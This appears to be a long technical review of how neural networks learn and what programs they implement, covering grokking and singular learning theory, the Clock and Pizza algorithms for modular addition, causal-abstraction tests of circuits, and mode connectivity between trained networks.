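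If the later solution has a lower λ and a loss that is no higher, only the constants could give the memorising region more probability at small n. Otherwise the posterior would favour the later solution at every n and would have no earlier solution to jump from. Cullen and colleagues therefore use λ to determine which solution the posterior favours, and treat when training reaches it as a matter of optimisation. They also point out that the number of examples stays fixed during grokking, so n can't stand in for training time.

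Knowing which solution the posterior favours may not help much in predicting how long the transition to it takes. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested a stronger claim than the antecedent hypothesis, that the change in free energy predicts a transition's duration. Of 500 networks trained on modular addition, 168 grokked, and a larger fall in free energy went with a longer wait, as predicted, but the fit was weak. In 60 runs of the toy model of superposition, the direction of the relationship depended on how transitions were detected, and Lakkapragada called the result inconclusive.

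Theorists have begun to connect the posterior with training more directly. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) studies gradient descent with random noise and finds a pull from less degenerate strata towards more degenerate ones. The pull becomes extremely strong near the more degenerate strata. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) models long training runs as diffusion through a porous space whose geometry depends on the learning coefficient. Both papers connect training to degeneracy, but neither shows that each jump in training has a counterpart in the posterior.

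### Polygons and procedures

The free energy formula describes the limit as n goes to infinity, but the transitions happen at a few hundred examples. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and use sampling to show that the formula works in their case. They could do that because the model has 18 parameters and a known list of critical points. Nobody has such a list for a large network, and sampling the whole posterior would be far harder.

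The polygons probably don't count as different programs either. Both the pentagon and the hexagon reconstruct features by adding up the arrows, measuring the sum's overlap with each arrow, adding a bias and setting negative results to zero. They differ in how many features they store and how accurately. A stored feature resembles a subroutine in that it can be present or absent, and training adds features one at a time. But turning the pentagon into a hexagon changes all the angles, lengths and biases, rather than just adding a part.

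In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied a network with one attention layer that must output the previous symbol at every position in a sequence. The network can follow either of two recognisable procedures, pooling information equally from all positions or attending only to the previous one and copying it. Copying the previous symbol is the first step of an induction head, a mechanism that language models use to continue patterns from earlier in a text.

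Lavie and colleagues calculated the posterior over attention patterns for different numbers of training sequences. With standard softmax attention, the most probable pattern jumps from pooling to copying at about 300 sequences. Samples from the posterior and networks trained with an ordinary optimiser showed the same jump at the same amount of data. Training matched the posterior more closely here than in the toy model of superposition, where training never jumped from pentagon to hexagon. But the comparison uses only networks at the end of training, so it shows how the final pattern depends on the amount of data and doesn't show whether the pattern jumps within a single run.

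They then replaced softmax with linear attention, a simplified form that uses the attention scores directly. As the data increased, the network first began to pool, and beyond about 400 sequences the most probable pattern shifted gradually towards copying. Both kinds of network learned to copy, but with linear attention copying never abruptly replaced pooling.

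## Two algorithms for modular addition and the boundary between them

The form of attention can also affect which of two procedures a network learns for modular addition. This kind of addition wraps around, as on a clock face. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59, using 80% of the 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible input pairs for training and the rest for testing.

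The network represents each number by an embedding, a list of values learned during training. It combines the embeddings of the inputs a and b, gives each of the 59 possible answers a score, or logit, and outputs the answer with the highest logit.

Training often arranges the embeddings in circles. On a circle with frequency k, the number a is at the angle wa, where w = 360° × k/59. With k = 1, the numbers go around the circle in their usual order, and with k = 17, each number is 17/59 of a turn past the previous number. A network usually has several circles with different frequencies.

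### The Clock adds angles

Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found a network that adds the two angles, and Zhong and colleagues call this algorithm the Clock. Since the network stores coordinates instead of angles, it relies on two identities from trigonometry:

cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(wa + wb) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

On an ordinary clock, 10 is at 300°, with coordinates (0.5, −0.866), and 3 is at 90°, with coordinates (0, 1). The identities give the point (0.866, 0.5), which is at 30°, the position of 1.

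The logit for a possible answer c is then cos(w(a + b − c)). In the example, the logit is 1 for the right answer, 0.866 for its neighbours 0 and 2, and lower for the rest.

The Clock has to multiply coordinates of a by coordinates of b. Attention can do this because it multiplies information from each position by a weight, and both the information and the weight can depend on the inputs.

### The Pizza averages points

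The Pizza algorithm starts from the same circle but takes the midpoint of the two embeddings. For 10 and 3 the midpoint is (0.25, 0.067), at an angle of 15°, half the 30° that marks the answer. The midpoint for 0 and 1 is also at 15°, and the midpoint for 6 and 7 is opposite, at 195°. All pairs that add up to 1 have midpoints on the same line through the centre. Every answer has its own line, and the points closest to that line form two opposite pizza slices.

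To find the answer, the network has to double the midpoint's angle, which turns both 15° and 195° into 30°. ReLU units can do this approximately. Two of them produce an absolute value, since |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, −z), and |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. For a midpoint (x, y), |x| − |y| therefore approximates the first coordinate of the doubled angle. The same calculation with the axes turned by 45° approximates the second. For 10 and 3, the results are 0.183 and 0.095, which give a point at 27°. The closest number on the clock is 1.

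The Pizza's logit is approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The second factor is the Clock's logit. The first is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is 0.97 for 0 and 1 but only 0.26 for 10 and 3. It is zero for pairs of points directly opposite each other. The pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 all have their midpoints at the centre, so the algorithm can't distinguish their different sums. No two of 59 evenly spaced points are exactly opposite, but the factor is still only 0.027 for the pairs closest to opposite.

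Using several circles can solve this problem, because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle can be close on another. Zhong and colleagues found three main circles in one network, each with a companion that places its nearly opposite numbers side by side. With only one circle, the network answered 32.8% of sums correctly. With the three main circles it reached 99.7%, with the three companions alone 16.7%, and with all six 100%. The network runs an imperfect copy of the Pizza algorithm on each main circle, and the copies compensate for one another's errors.

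### Two measurements

Zhong and colleagues compared a transformer with ordinary attention to one with constant attention, which always gives both inputs the same weight. Constant attention can add the embeddings but can't multiply them. They used two measures to tell the algorithms apart.

Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a logit responds to small changes in the two embeddings. It is the cosine similarity between the logit's gradients with respect to each embedding, averaged over 100 random choices of a, b and c. The Pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the embeddings, so the two gradients are identical and the measure is 100%. For the Clock formula, the cosine is cos(w(a − b)), which averages to zero over all pairs of inputs.

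Distance irrelevance is calculated from the logits of correct answers only. It is the standard deviation of these logits among input pairs with the same difference a − b, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation across all pairs. A low value means that the difference between the inputs largely determines the logit, as the Pizza's first factor implies.

| | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
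|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

The constant-attention network matches the Pizza closely on both measures. The other network matches the Clock less closely, since 33% is well above the formula's average of zero.

A third test compared the formulas directly with the constant-attention network's logits, using one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained between 99.18% and 99.28% of the variance, and the Clock formula about 75%. Because the formulas differ only by a factor that is never negative, the Clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance even in a perfect Pizza, so the 75% doesn't mean that the network was mostly a Clock.

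### Turning attention up

To study the cases in between, Zhong and colleagues introduced an attention rate α. If M is the table of attention weights that the network computes and J is a table of ones, the network uses

αM + (1 − α)J.

At α = 0 attention is constant, and at α = 1 it is ordinary. In the first set of runs, each network had a width (the number of values in an embedding) of 128 and a random α between 0 and 1. In the second, the width also varied at random from 32 to 512. Most networks computed every test sum correctly, and Zhong and colleagues kept only those.

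Low attention rates mostly produced Pizzas and high ones mostly produced Clocks. The attention rate at which the majority switched from Pizzas to Clocks rose with the network's width, along an almost straight boundary. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but helps attention less, because each attention weight is still a single number.

Zhong and colleagues describe the transition as sharp, but also as continuous, with some networks in between. They located the boundary by using logistic regression to estimate how α and width affect the probability of an outcome. The outcomes were a gradient symmetricity above 98% and a distance irrelevance below 0.6. The boundary therefore marks where one outcome becomes more likely than the other, and it depends on those cutoffs. A network can still learn the less likely algorithm. After several attempts, they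 obtained a Pizza from a network with full attention and a width of 1,024, with a gradient symmetricity of 99.5% and a distance irrelevance of 0.156.

Zhong and colleagues suggest that the networks in between may be hybrids that run the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. A network with three circles could have anywhere from zero to three Clocks. Both measures describe the network as a whole, so we can't tell from an intermediate value whether the circles use different algorithms or each circle mixes the two.

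The boundary also does not cover most of the networks. Circular embeddings appeared in only 34% of the one-layer networks and in 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. In others, the embeddings formed lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those algorithms for later work to analyze.

### Which algorithm training selects

Zhong and colleagues trained a new network from scratch for each point in these experiments, rather than raising α in a trained Pizza network until it became a Clock. Changing α also changes the parameter-function map, so the same weights can compute one function at α = 0.3 and another at α = 0.7. Changing the width changes the number of dimensions in parameter space. The boundary therefore separates settings chosen before training. It shows which algorithm training tends to produce at those settings, but not where one algorithm changes into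 the other within a single parameter space.

A single parameter space can contain both algorithms, though. With ordinary attention, each input gets a weight of ½ if the attention scores for the two positions are always equal. Doubling the weights that process the attended information then gives the same result as constant attention. The parameter space at α = 1 therefore contains an exact copy of every constant-attention network of the same size, including the Pizzas.

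A path through that space could lead from a Pizza to a Clock. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, searched for paths between separately trained transformers that add modulo 97. They found paths on which accuracy never fell below 99.85%, and they conjecture that all the settings with such low loss form one connected region. If the conjecture also holds for Zhong and colleagues' networks, a path between the two algorithms can keep the loss low throughout. But Tian and colleagues did not classify their networks as Clocks or Pizzas, so it isn't clear whether any of their paths connected one to the other.

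### The case for one algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of the same abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, of the numbers from 0 to 90 that leave remainder 3 when divided by 7, only 10 leaves remainder 10 when divided by 13.

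The theorem can't split addition modulo 59 this way because 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use an approximate version of the theorem. A hidden unit tuned to one frequency responds to a group of answers that lie close together on that frequency's circle. Units tuned to another frequency respond to different groups, and the right answer gets the most support overall.

They model the total score for an answer c as the sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the network's frequencies w, and prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only logarithmically with the modulus. By their formula, with 59 possible answers, four random frequencies give at least a 50% chance that the right answer outscores every other by more than a tenth of its own score. Eight frequencies are enough for 5,900 possible answers.

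McCracken and colleagues tested this account on transformers and on simpler networks without attention, with one to four layers. In the first layer, the values of most units closely matched the sum of two waves of the same frequency, one in a and one in b. Replacing the units' values with these fitted waves often left accuracy unchanged. In the later layers of transformers, fitting some units also required a term that depends on a + b. The number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically with the modulus in every type of network they compared.

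This is good evidence for a shared strategy, but it doesn't show that the Clock and the Pizza are the same at every level. McCracken and colleagues accept that very different Clock and Pizza circuits can carry out the algorithm they describe, just as two programs can search a graph in the same order using different data structures. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) cites the Clock and the Pizza as separate solutions and also mentions the account that unifies them.

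### How many programs there are

The number of programs depends on which differences count. With 59 numbers there are 29 possible circles, because frequencies k and 59 − k give mirror images. Suppose a network uses three of these circles and runs either the Clock or the Pizza algorithm on each.

| What two correct networks must share to count as the same program | Number of programs |
|---|---|
| Their answers | 1 |
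| The strategy of combining several frequencies | 1 |
| The number of circles that run the Clock | 4 |
| The three frequencies and the algorithm on each | 29,232 |

Any of these rules could provide program labels for this set of networks. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* says that deciding whether two programs are essentially the same is subjective, and stricter rules for sameness result in more distinct algorithms. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives another description, of two-layer networks. Each hidden unit provides a noisy signal at one frequency, and the units together reach the answer by something like a majority vote.

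In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. They argue that ignoring the level of abstraction has absurd consequences, so their definition applies only at a chosen level.

They tested the idea on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built transformers by hand using six methods, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each. They used the networks' internal values to score how hard it was to tell two methods apart, from 0 (easily distinguishable) to 1 (indistinguishable). The score averaged 0.43 between sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting methods. A strict cutoff separates all six methods, while a looser one could merge the sorting methods into one program.

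### Do the circuits differ at all?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, claim that the two kinds of transformer also process the numbers in nearly the same way at a lower level. This goes beyond a disagreement about levels, in which both sides could be right. They looked at the hidden units just after attention, before the ReLU, and grouped them by frequency. In a pure Clock, the values in each group should trace a circle, because attention has already added the angles. In a Pizza, they should fill a disc, because the midpoints lie inside the circle.

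Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one of each kind, and both showed a disc. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in each. They then trained 703 networks of each kind and recorded which inputs activated each hidden unit most strongly. In both kinds, these were mostly pairs in which a and b were equal or close together. They conclude that the pure Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

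Their theorem about these shapes assumes that each unit adds a wave in *a* to a wave in *b*. This assumption rules out multiplication, so the case against the Clock depends on how well real units fit it. Most fit it well, but in the networks with ordinary attention, a few first-layer units also had a term in *a* + *b*, which requires multiplication. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues interpret this as attention doing a small amount of multiplication. In a related workshop paper, *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, they report that both kinds of transformer have Pizza-like units in the first layer and Clock-like interactions later. The later similarity is less surprising because both formulas end with a term in *a* + *b* − *c*.

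Their own measurements also give a reason to distinguish the two. They recalculated gradient symmetricity using every combination of a, b and c, and compared the two kinds of transformer using a distance that is zero for identical distributions. The distance was 0.78 for gradient symmetricity and 0.21 for distance irrelevance, but only about 0.02 to 0.03 for the inputs that activated the units most strongly.

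Zhong and colleagues' experiments with single circles also point to a difference. When they kept only one circle in the constant-attention network, accuracy fell to zero at certain values of a − b, as expected from the Pizza algorithm's weakness with antipodal pairs. In the network with ordinary attention, accuracy didn't depend on a − b. If both networks run the same algorithm, something else must explain why they fail on different inputs.

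However, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that the two kinds of transformer overlap on both of Zhong and colleagues' measures, so neither measure is always enough to tell them apart. The networks with ordinary attention were spread widely between two simpler kinds of network without attention, one that adds the embeddings and one that keeps them separate. This spread looks more like a range of mixtures than two well-separated groups.

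## Whether a network implements only one program

The dispute over whether the Clock and the Pizza are one algorithm or two rests on the assumption that each network has a single correct label. Partitioning parameter space rests on the same assumption, because a partition puts every network in exactly one region. Testing this assumption requires defining what it means for a network to implement a program.

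### Swapping values between inputs

Different programs can give the same outputs, so researchers test whether a network implements a given program by changing something inside the network and checking whether the corresponding change to the program has the same effect. This approach is called causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out a general theory of it, and *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses it to define what it means for a system to implement a computation.

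Here, a program is a set of variables, each with a rule that calculates it from earlier ones. A mapping assigns each variable its own group of hidden units and translates the group's values into values of the variable. The network implements the program if fixing a group at new values always has the same effect in the network as fixing the corresponding variable has in the program. The new values usually come from running the network on another input.

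Take XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of two bits, a and b, is 1. One program, "either but not both", calculates whether either bit is 1 and whether both are, and returns 1 if the first is true and the second is false. Another program, "one without the other", calculates "a without b" and "b without a" and returns 1 if either is true. Two small ReLU networks also compute XOR, answering 1 if y is above ½:

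- The counting network has h₁ = max(0, a + b), h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1) and y = h₁ − 2h₂.
- The difference network has h₁ = max(0, a − b), h₂ = max(0, b − a) and y = h₁ + h₂.

In the counting network, "either" is true when h₁ is at least 1, and "both" is true when h₂ is 1. On the input (1, 0), the network's answer is 1. If we replace h₂ with its value on (1, 1), y falls to −1 and the answer becomes 0, as "either but not both" predicts. Every other swap also gives the predicted answer.

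Swaps can also rule out a program that matches the network's ordinary output on all four inputs. In one such program, h₁ = 1 means "exactly one bit is 1", and the output is 1 when this is true and "both" is false. But if we replace h₁ on (1, 0) with its value from (1, 1), which is 2, this program outputs 0 and the network outputs 1.

The counting network can't implement "one without the other", because its hidden values are the same for (1, 0) and (0, 1) and can't be used to tell which bit is 1. The difference network can't implement "either but not both", because its hidden values are the same for (0, 0) and (1, 1). Each network therefore implements only one of these two programs, no matter which mapping is used.

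### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that can pass a given set of tests. They trained small networks on logic gates so that they could search exhaustively for explanations. One XOR network had two hidden layers of three units each.

The network contained 85 perfect circuits, which are subnetworks that still give the right answers when everything else is deleted. Assigning a logic gate to each unit in every way consistent with its activations gave an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

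They also started from a program and searched for groups of units that matched its variables under swaps. They listed 56 XOR formulas that a network of this depth could implement and tested two by hand. Both matched perfectly, with 159 mappings in total.

In a repeat of the experiment with two to five units per hidden layer, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks with no valid explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on up to four gates at once reduced the number of explanations but didn't make them unique.

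The totals overstate the number of different programs because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations, and a circuit with one extra harmless connection as a new circuit. But a single network passed the swap test for two different algorithms, which is a counterexample to the rule that each network gets only one label.

Work on larger models supports the same conclusion. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour in a language model. The number of possible circuits grows so quickly with the model's size that some must produce nearly the same output, and a small difference in output doesn't change an answer that leads by a clear margin. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that, in real models, alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its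 answer and less common when it was confident, which the argument about margins would not by itself predict.

### Mappings that do the work themselves

A mapping that mixes variables can turn one program into another. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit that compares two bits, compares two others, and then checks whether the comparisons agree. A second circuit calculates the final answer directly from all four bits. It also makes the first comparison but never uses the result. Since the first comparison and the final answer together determine the second comparison, a reversible mapping converts the second circuit into the first.

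Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved how far this can go. If the mapping can be any reversible function of a layer's values, every program for a task matches every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as texts can.
- Every layer has different hidden values for different inputs.
- In every layer, some hidden values lead to each possible answer.
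- The network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the program's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Under the second condition, hidden values identify the input, so a mapping can calculate any program variable from them. After a swap, it can also calculate the program's answer and set the hidden values to ones that produce it. The mapping then acts as a lookup table, so we can learn almost nothing about the network from a perfect match. The theorem doesn't apply to the counting and difference networks because each produces the same hidden values for two inputs.

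Sutter and colleagues tested this on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In each text, one of two people gives something to the other, and the model must name the recipient. The program had one inner variable, recording whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a nonlinear mapping, untrained models of every size matched the program on 100% of swaps. The result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the models can do the task, because these untrained models can't.

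However, when the test used names that were not in the mapping's training data, none of the mappings tried worked for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. The fully trained model still matched perfectly. The first mapping had apparently memorised details about particular names, so testing on new inputs can expose at least some empty matches.

### Trying the replies on XOR

The simplest reply is to restrict which mappings count. Philosophers faced a similar problem when they asked which physical systems implement a computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard recount that early answers required only some mapping from physical states to program states, and that many came to consider this too lenient. David Chalmers responded that the system must also divide into parts whose causal relations match the program's.

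A common restriction for neural networks is that the mapping must be linear. In the 410-million-parameter model, the match under linear mappings followed the model's progress on the task fairly closely, but a sufficiently complex nonlinear mapping matched almost perfectly throughout training.

But a linear mapping can also be misleading. Suppose we add a unit g = max(0, a + b − 1) to the difference network, with an outgoing weight of 0. It records whether both bits are 1 but has no effect on the output. We test the program "either but not both", with "both" as its only inner variable. The mapping reads "both" from g and, during a swap, holds h₁ + g fixed instead of h₁. Raising g by 1 therefore lowers h₁ by 1, which lowers y by 1.

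On input (1, 0), replacing g's value with its value on (1, 1) changes the answer from 1 to 0. On (1, 1), using g's value from (0, 0) changes the answer from 0 to 1. The results match the program's predictions for all 16 combinations of inputs, even though g isn't connected to the output.

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in language models. A parasite feature gets its information from one direction in a layer's values and its influence on the output from an unrelated direction. In Pythia-1B, a rotation followed by a linear map on only two coordinates was enough to make the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural, a rule that a competent model of English would not use.

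A more plausible program can fail in the same way. Sutter and colleagues found a mapping for the carried 1 in two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B, and swaps changed the tens digit as expected. Yet deleting the two directions involved lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This strongly suggests that addition doesn't depend on them, but models can sometimes compensate for deleted parts.

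A stricter rule requires each variable to correspond to whole units. This rejects the false reading in the XOR example, because changing g alone does nothing, but it would also reject real variables that are spread across many units. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) instead assumes that the system has low rank, and proves that an algorithm can then find a causal abstraction. This assumption suits cases where many units carry out similar functions.

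Another reply is to prefer the shortest description, an idea that researchers also use to split a network's weights into parts. If the basic steps are AND, OR and NOT, "either but not both" takes four steps and "one without the other" takes five, so program length alone would give the difference network with the idle unit the wrong label. Counting the mapping's extra term as one more step produces a tie. If "x and not y" is also a basic step, both programs take three steps, and counting the extra term favours the right label. The result depends on the list of basic steps and on how much the mapping's complexity counts, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* finds no principled way to make that trade-off.

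It works better here to test with several kinds of intervention. Deleting g from the difference network changes no answers, but deleting h₂ from the counting network, where "both" matters, changes the answer on (1, 1) from 0 to 1. A mapping that passes the swap test can therefore fail a deletion test. In real models, though, the tests may conflict. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports that setting neurons to zero and replacing their values with those from other inputs led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons.

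Some competing labels describe the same network at different levels. The counting network also implements "count the ones and return 1 if the count is one". The count determines the values of "either" and "both", so the two descriptions don't conflict, and a map of parameter space could include both labels if it stated the level of each. But "either but not both" isn't a more or less detailed version of "one without the other", so accepting several levels doesn't justify the false reading of the difference network. Méloux and colleagues kept the kind of simplification fixed, so differences in level don't explain their results either.

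### A program that tests of single parts miss

Tests can also miss a program that is certainly there. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied methods from neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers. Engineers completely understand this chip, which fetches instructions from memory, holds numbers in small stores called registers, and does arithmetic with circuits such as adders.

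Jonas and Kording disabled the simulated chip's 3,510 transistors one at a time while it ran three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game, even though the transistors form general-purpose parts such as adders and the instructions for each game come from memory. A researcher who concluded from these results that the chip has a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be wrong. Jonas and Kording suggest that the experiment would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation.

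Language model circuits present a similar difficulty. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds that circuits made of large components, such as whole layers of neurons, are consistent across examples of a task but overlap heavily between tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons are more specific to a task but vary from one example to the next.

### Two routes to the same answer

A single network can also contain both ways of computing XOR. Let r₁ be the output of the difference network and r₂ the output of the counting network, and let a larger network compute y = p·r₁ + q·r₂. The larger network outputs 1 if y is above ½, so it is correct whenever p + q is above ½. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), researchers have found a similar arrangement in Llama-2 7B, where several circuits produce the answer in parallel.

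When p and q are both 1, deleting either route alone doesn't change any answers, so testing one route at a time would suggest that neither matters. Deleting both shows that the network needs at least one. If we set the two routes to values from different inputs, the network behaves as follows.

| p | q | The answer is 1 when |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | r₁ = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | r₁ = 1 or r₂ = 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | r₁ = 1 and r₂ = 1 |
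| 0.3 | 1 | r₂ = 1 |

The cutoff for answering 1 sets the exact borders between these labels, at p = 0.5 and q = 0.5. Along the line p + q = 1, the output is exactly right on all four inputs, so the loss is zero everywhere on the line. With a cutoff of 0.5, the label changes once, at q = 0.5. With a cutoff of 0.3, it changes at q = 0.3 and again at q = 0.7, and between those points either route can produce a 1. The line then contains three programs instead of two, although no weight, output or ordinary answer has changed. People who agree on a network's exact position in parameter space can therefore disagree about which program it runs.

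The ends of the line don't depend on the cutoff. At q = 0 the network becomes more degenerate regardless of the test used to label it, as the six-weight network does at v = 0.

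## Following paths between trained networks

In the network with two routes to XOR, the loss is zero along a whole line, even though the networks at its two ends run different programs. Researchers have studied similar paths between trained networks. If A and B are the weights of two networks with the same architecture, linear interpolation gives networks with weights (1 − t)·A + t·B, for t from 0 to 1. The loss barrier is the highest loss on this line minus the average loss of its two ends. Mode connectivity means that a path of low loss, straight or curved, joins two well-trained solutions, which are called modes.

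### Around the barrier

Networks on the straight line between two independently trained networks usually perform badly. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starting points on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. Halfway between two VGG-16 networks, the test error reached 90%, no better than guessing. For another architecture, the highest error on the line was 66%.

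They then allowed the path one bend. They repeatedly picked a random point on the path and moved the bend to lower the loss there. Loss and test error were nearly constant along the resulting paths. The paths weren't unique. Two paths between the same pair of networks had bends 29.6 apart, while the networks themselves were 50 apart.

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, independently found such paths by another method. They placed a chain of intermediate networks between two trained networks and moved each one sideways to lower its loss. Along the resulting paths, the training loss stayed close to its value at the ends, though the test error rose slightly. They suggested that good solutions are points in one connected region rather than the bottoms of separate valleys. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface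 Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, later found multidimensional low-loss regions that connect many trained networks.

More recent methods work on more kinds of network. In *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2025) connected newer types of network, including compact transformers, and networks trained with different settings. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, ten searches for a path between networks trained on modular addition gave similar results.

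The networks along these paths aren't just rescaled copies of one another. Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of a network at one end with those of a network 40% of the way along the path. This lowered the error as much as averaging the predictions of the two end networks did, so the network partway along must have made different mistakes from the end network it was paired with. We can't tell from this result whether they used different methods.

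### A barrier between identical programs

Two networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units can have a barrier between them. The six-weight network, which returns the larger of its two inputs, has hidden units with incoming weights (1, 0) and (−1, 1), and both output weights are 1. Suppose B is the same network with its hidden units swapped. Halfway between the two networks, both hidden units have incoming weights (0, 0.5), so each computes half of x₂ and the network returns x₂. For the inputs 5 and 3, it returns 3 instead of 5, and the squared error rises from 0 to 4.

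If the network had a third, blank hidden unit, the two units could trade places through it with no error at any point. The straight line would still have the same barrier, so the barrier doesn't enclose either copy.

In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) reordered the units of one network to match those of another before interpolating between the two. One of their methods pairs units that respond similarly to the training data, and another pairs units with similar weights. A three-layer network with 512 units per layer has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ orderings, and finding the best match between weights is NP-hard, so they used an approximate search that takes seconds to minutes. Reordering removed the barrier between independently trained ResNets, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a much larger set of pictures, it lowered the barrier but didn't remove it.

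The remaining barrier could mean that the two ImageNet networks work differently, or that the search missed a better ordering. Ainsworth and colleagues suspect that wider networks would have a lower barrier. They also constructed a pair of good solutions that no reordering can connect by a low-loss line. Since ordinary training doesn't seem to find such pairs, they attribute linear connectivity to training rather than to the architecture.

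Matching also works better for pairs of networks than for larger groups. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that existing evidence shows only that each pair has a suitable ordering. A single ordering that aligns a network with all the others at once would be stronger evidence of one shared region. The paper's experiments with three networks suggest that wider networks come closer to having such an ordering.

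Two networks can differ only in the order of their hidden units and still have a loss barrier on every path between them. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) studies linear networks with invertible weight matrices. With two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, the first matrix has either a positive or a negative determinant. The determinant can't change sign without passing through zero, where the network loses information it needs, so the zero-loss solutions form two separate pieces. Swapping the hidden units flips the sign and moves a network from one piece to the other, so networks in different pieces can still implement the same program.

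### Networks that rely on different cues

Researchers can compare the programs at the two ends of a path more easily if they know what each network relies on. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) added a small box to CIFAR-10 pictures, whose position indicated the correct class. Networks trained on these pictures learned to use the box's position, while networks trained without boxes had to recognise the object.

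They call two networks mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave their performance intact. For example, moving the box at random greatly lowered the accuracy of a network that relied on it but didn't affect one that used the object. This tests behaviour on altered inputs, so it can show that two networks use different information but not that they process the same information differently. The Clock and the Pizza both use all the information in both inputs, so the test could class them as similar.

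Curved paths of low loss connected box-readers to object-recognisers, but straight lines between them had barriers, even after Lubana and colleagues reordered the units. The curved paths are consistent with a 2021 theorem by Simsek and colleagues that, for certain smooth activation functions, one spare unit per layer is enough to connect all zero-loss solutions. The theorem holds whichever features of the data the networks use.

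The curved paths kept the loss low only on the kind of data used to find them. On pictures with altered boxes, accuracy necessarily changed along each path, because the networks at its two ends respond differently to those pictures.

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks are mechanistically dissimilar if no low-loss line connects them, even after allowing for symmetries such as reordering neurons. For a simplified network with one hidden layer, they prove that two networks relying on features of different complexity can't be linearly connected. This theorem is a case of the conjecture's converse, so it doesn't prove the conjecture itself.

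They acknowledge that different mechanisms don't always produce a loss barrier. Suppose a cue c and a shape s always have the same value, 0 or 1, in the training data. One network returns c and another returns s. Every network on the line between them returns (1 − t)·c + t·s and has zero training loss. On a new input with c = 1 and s = 0, the output falls steadily from 1 to 0 as t increases from 0 to 1, because the network shifts from using the cue to using the shape.

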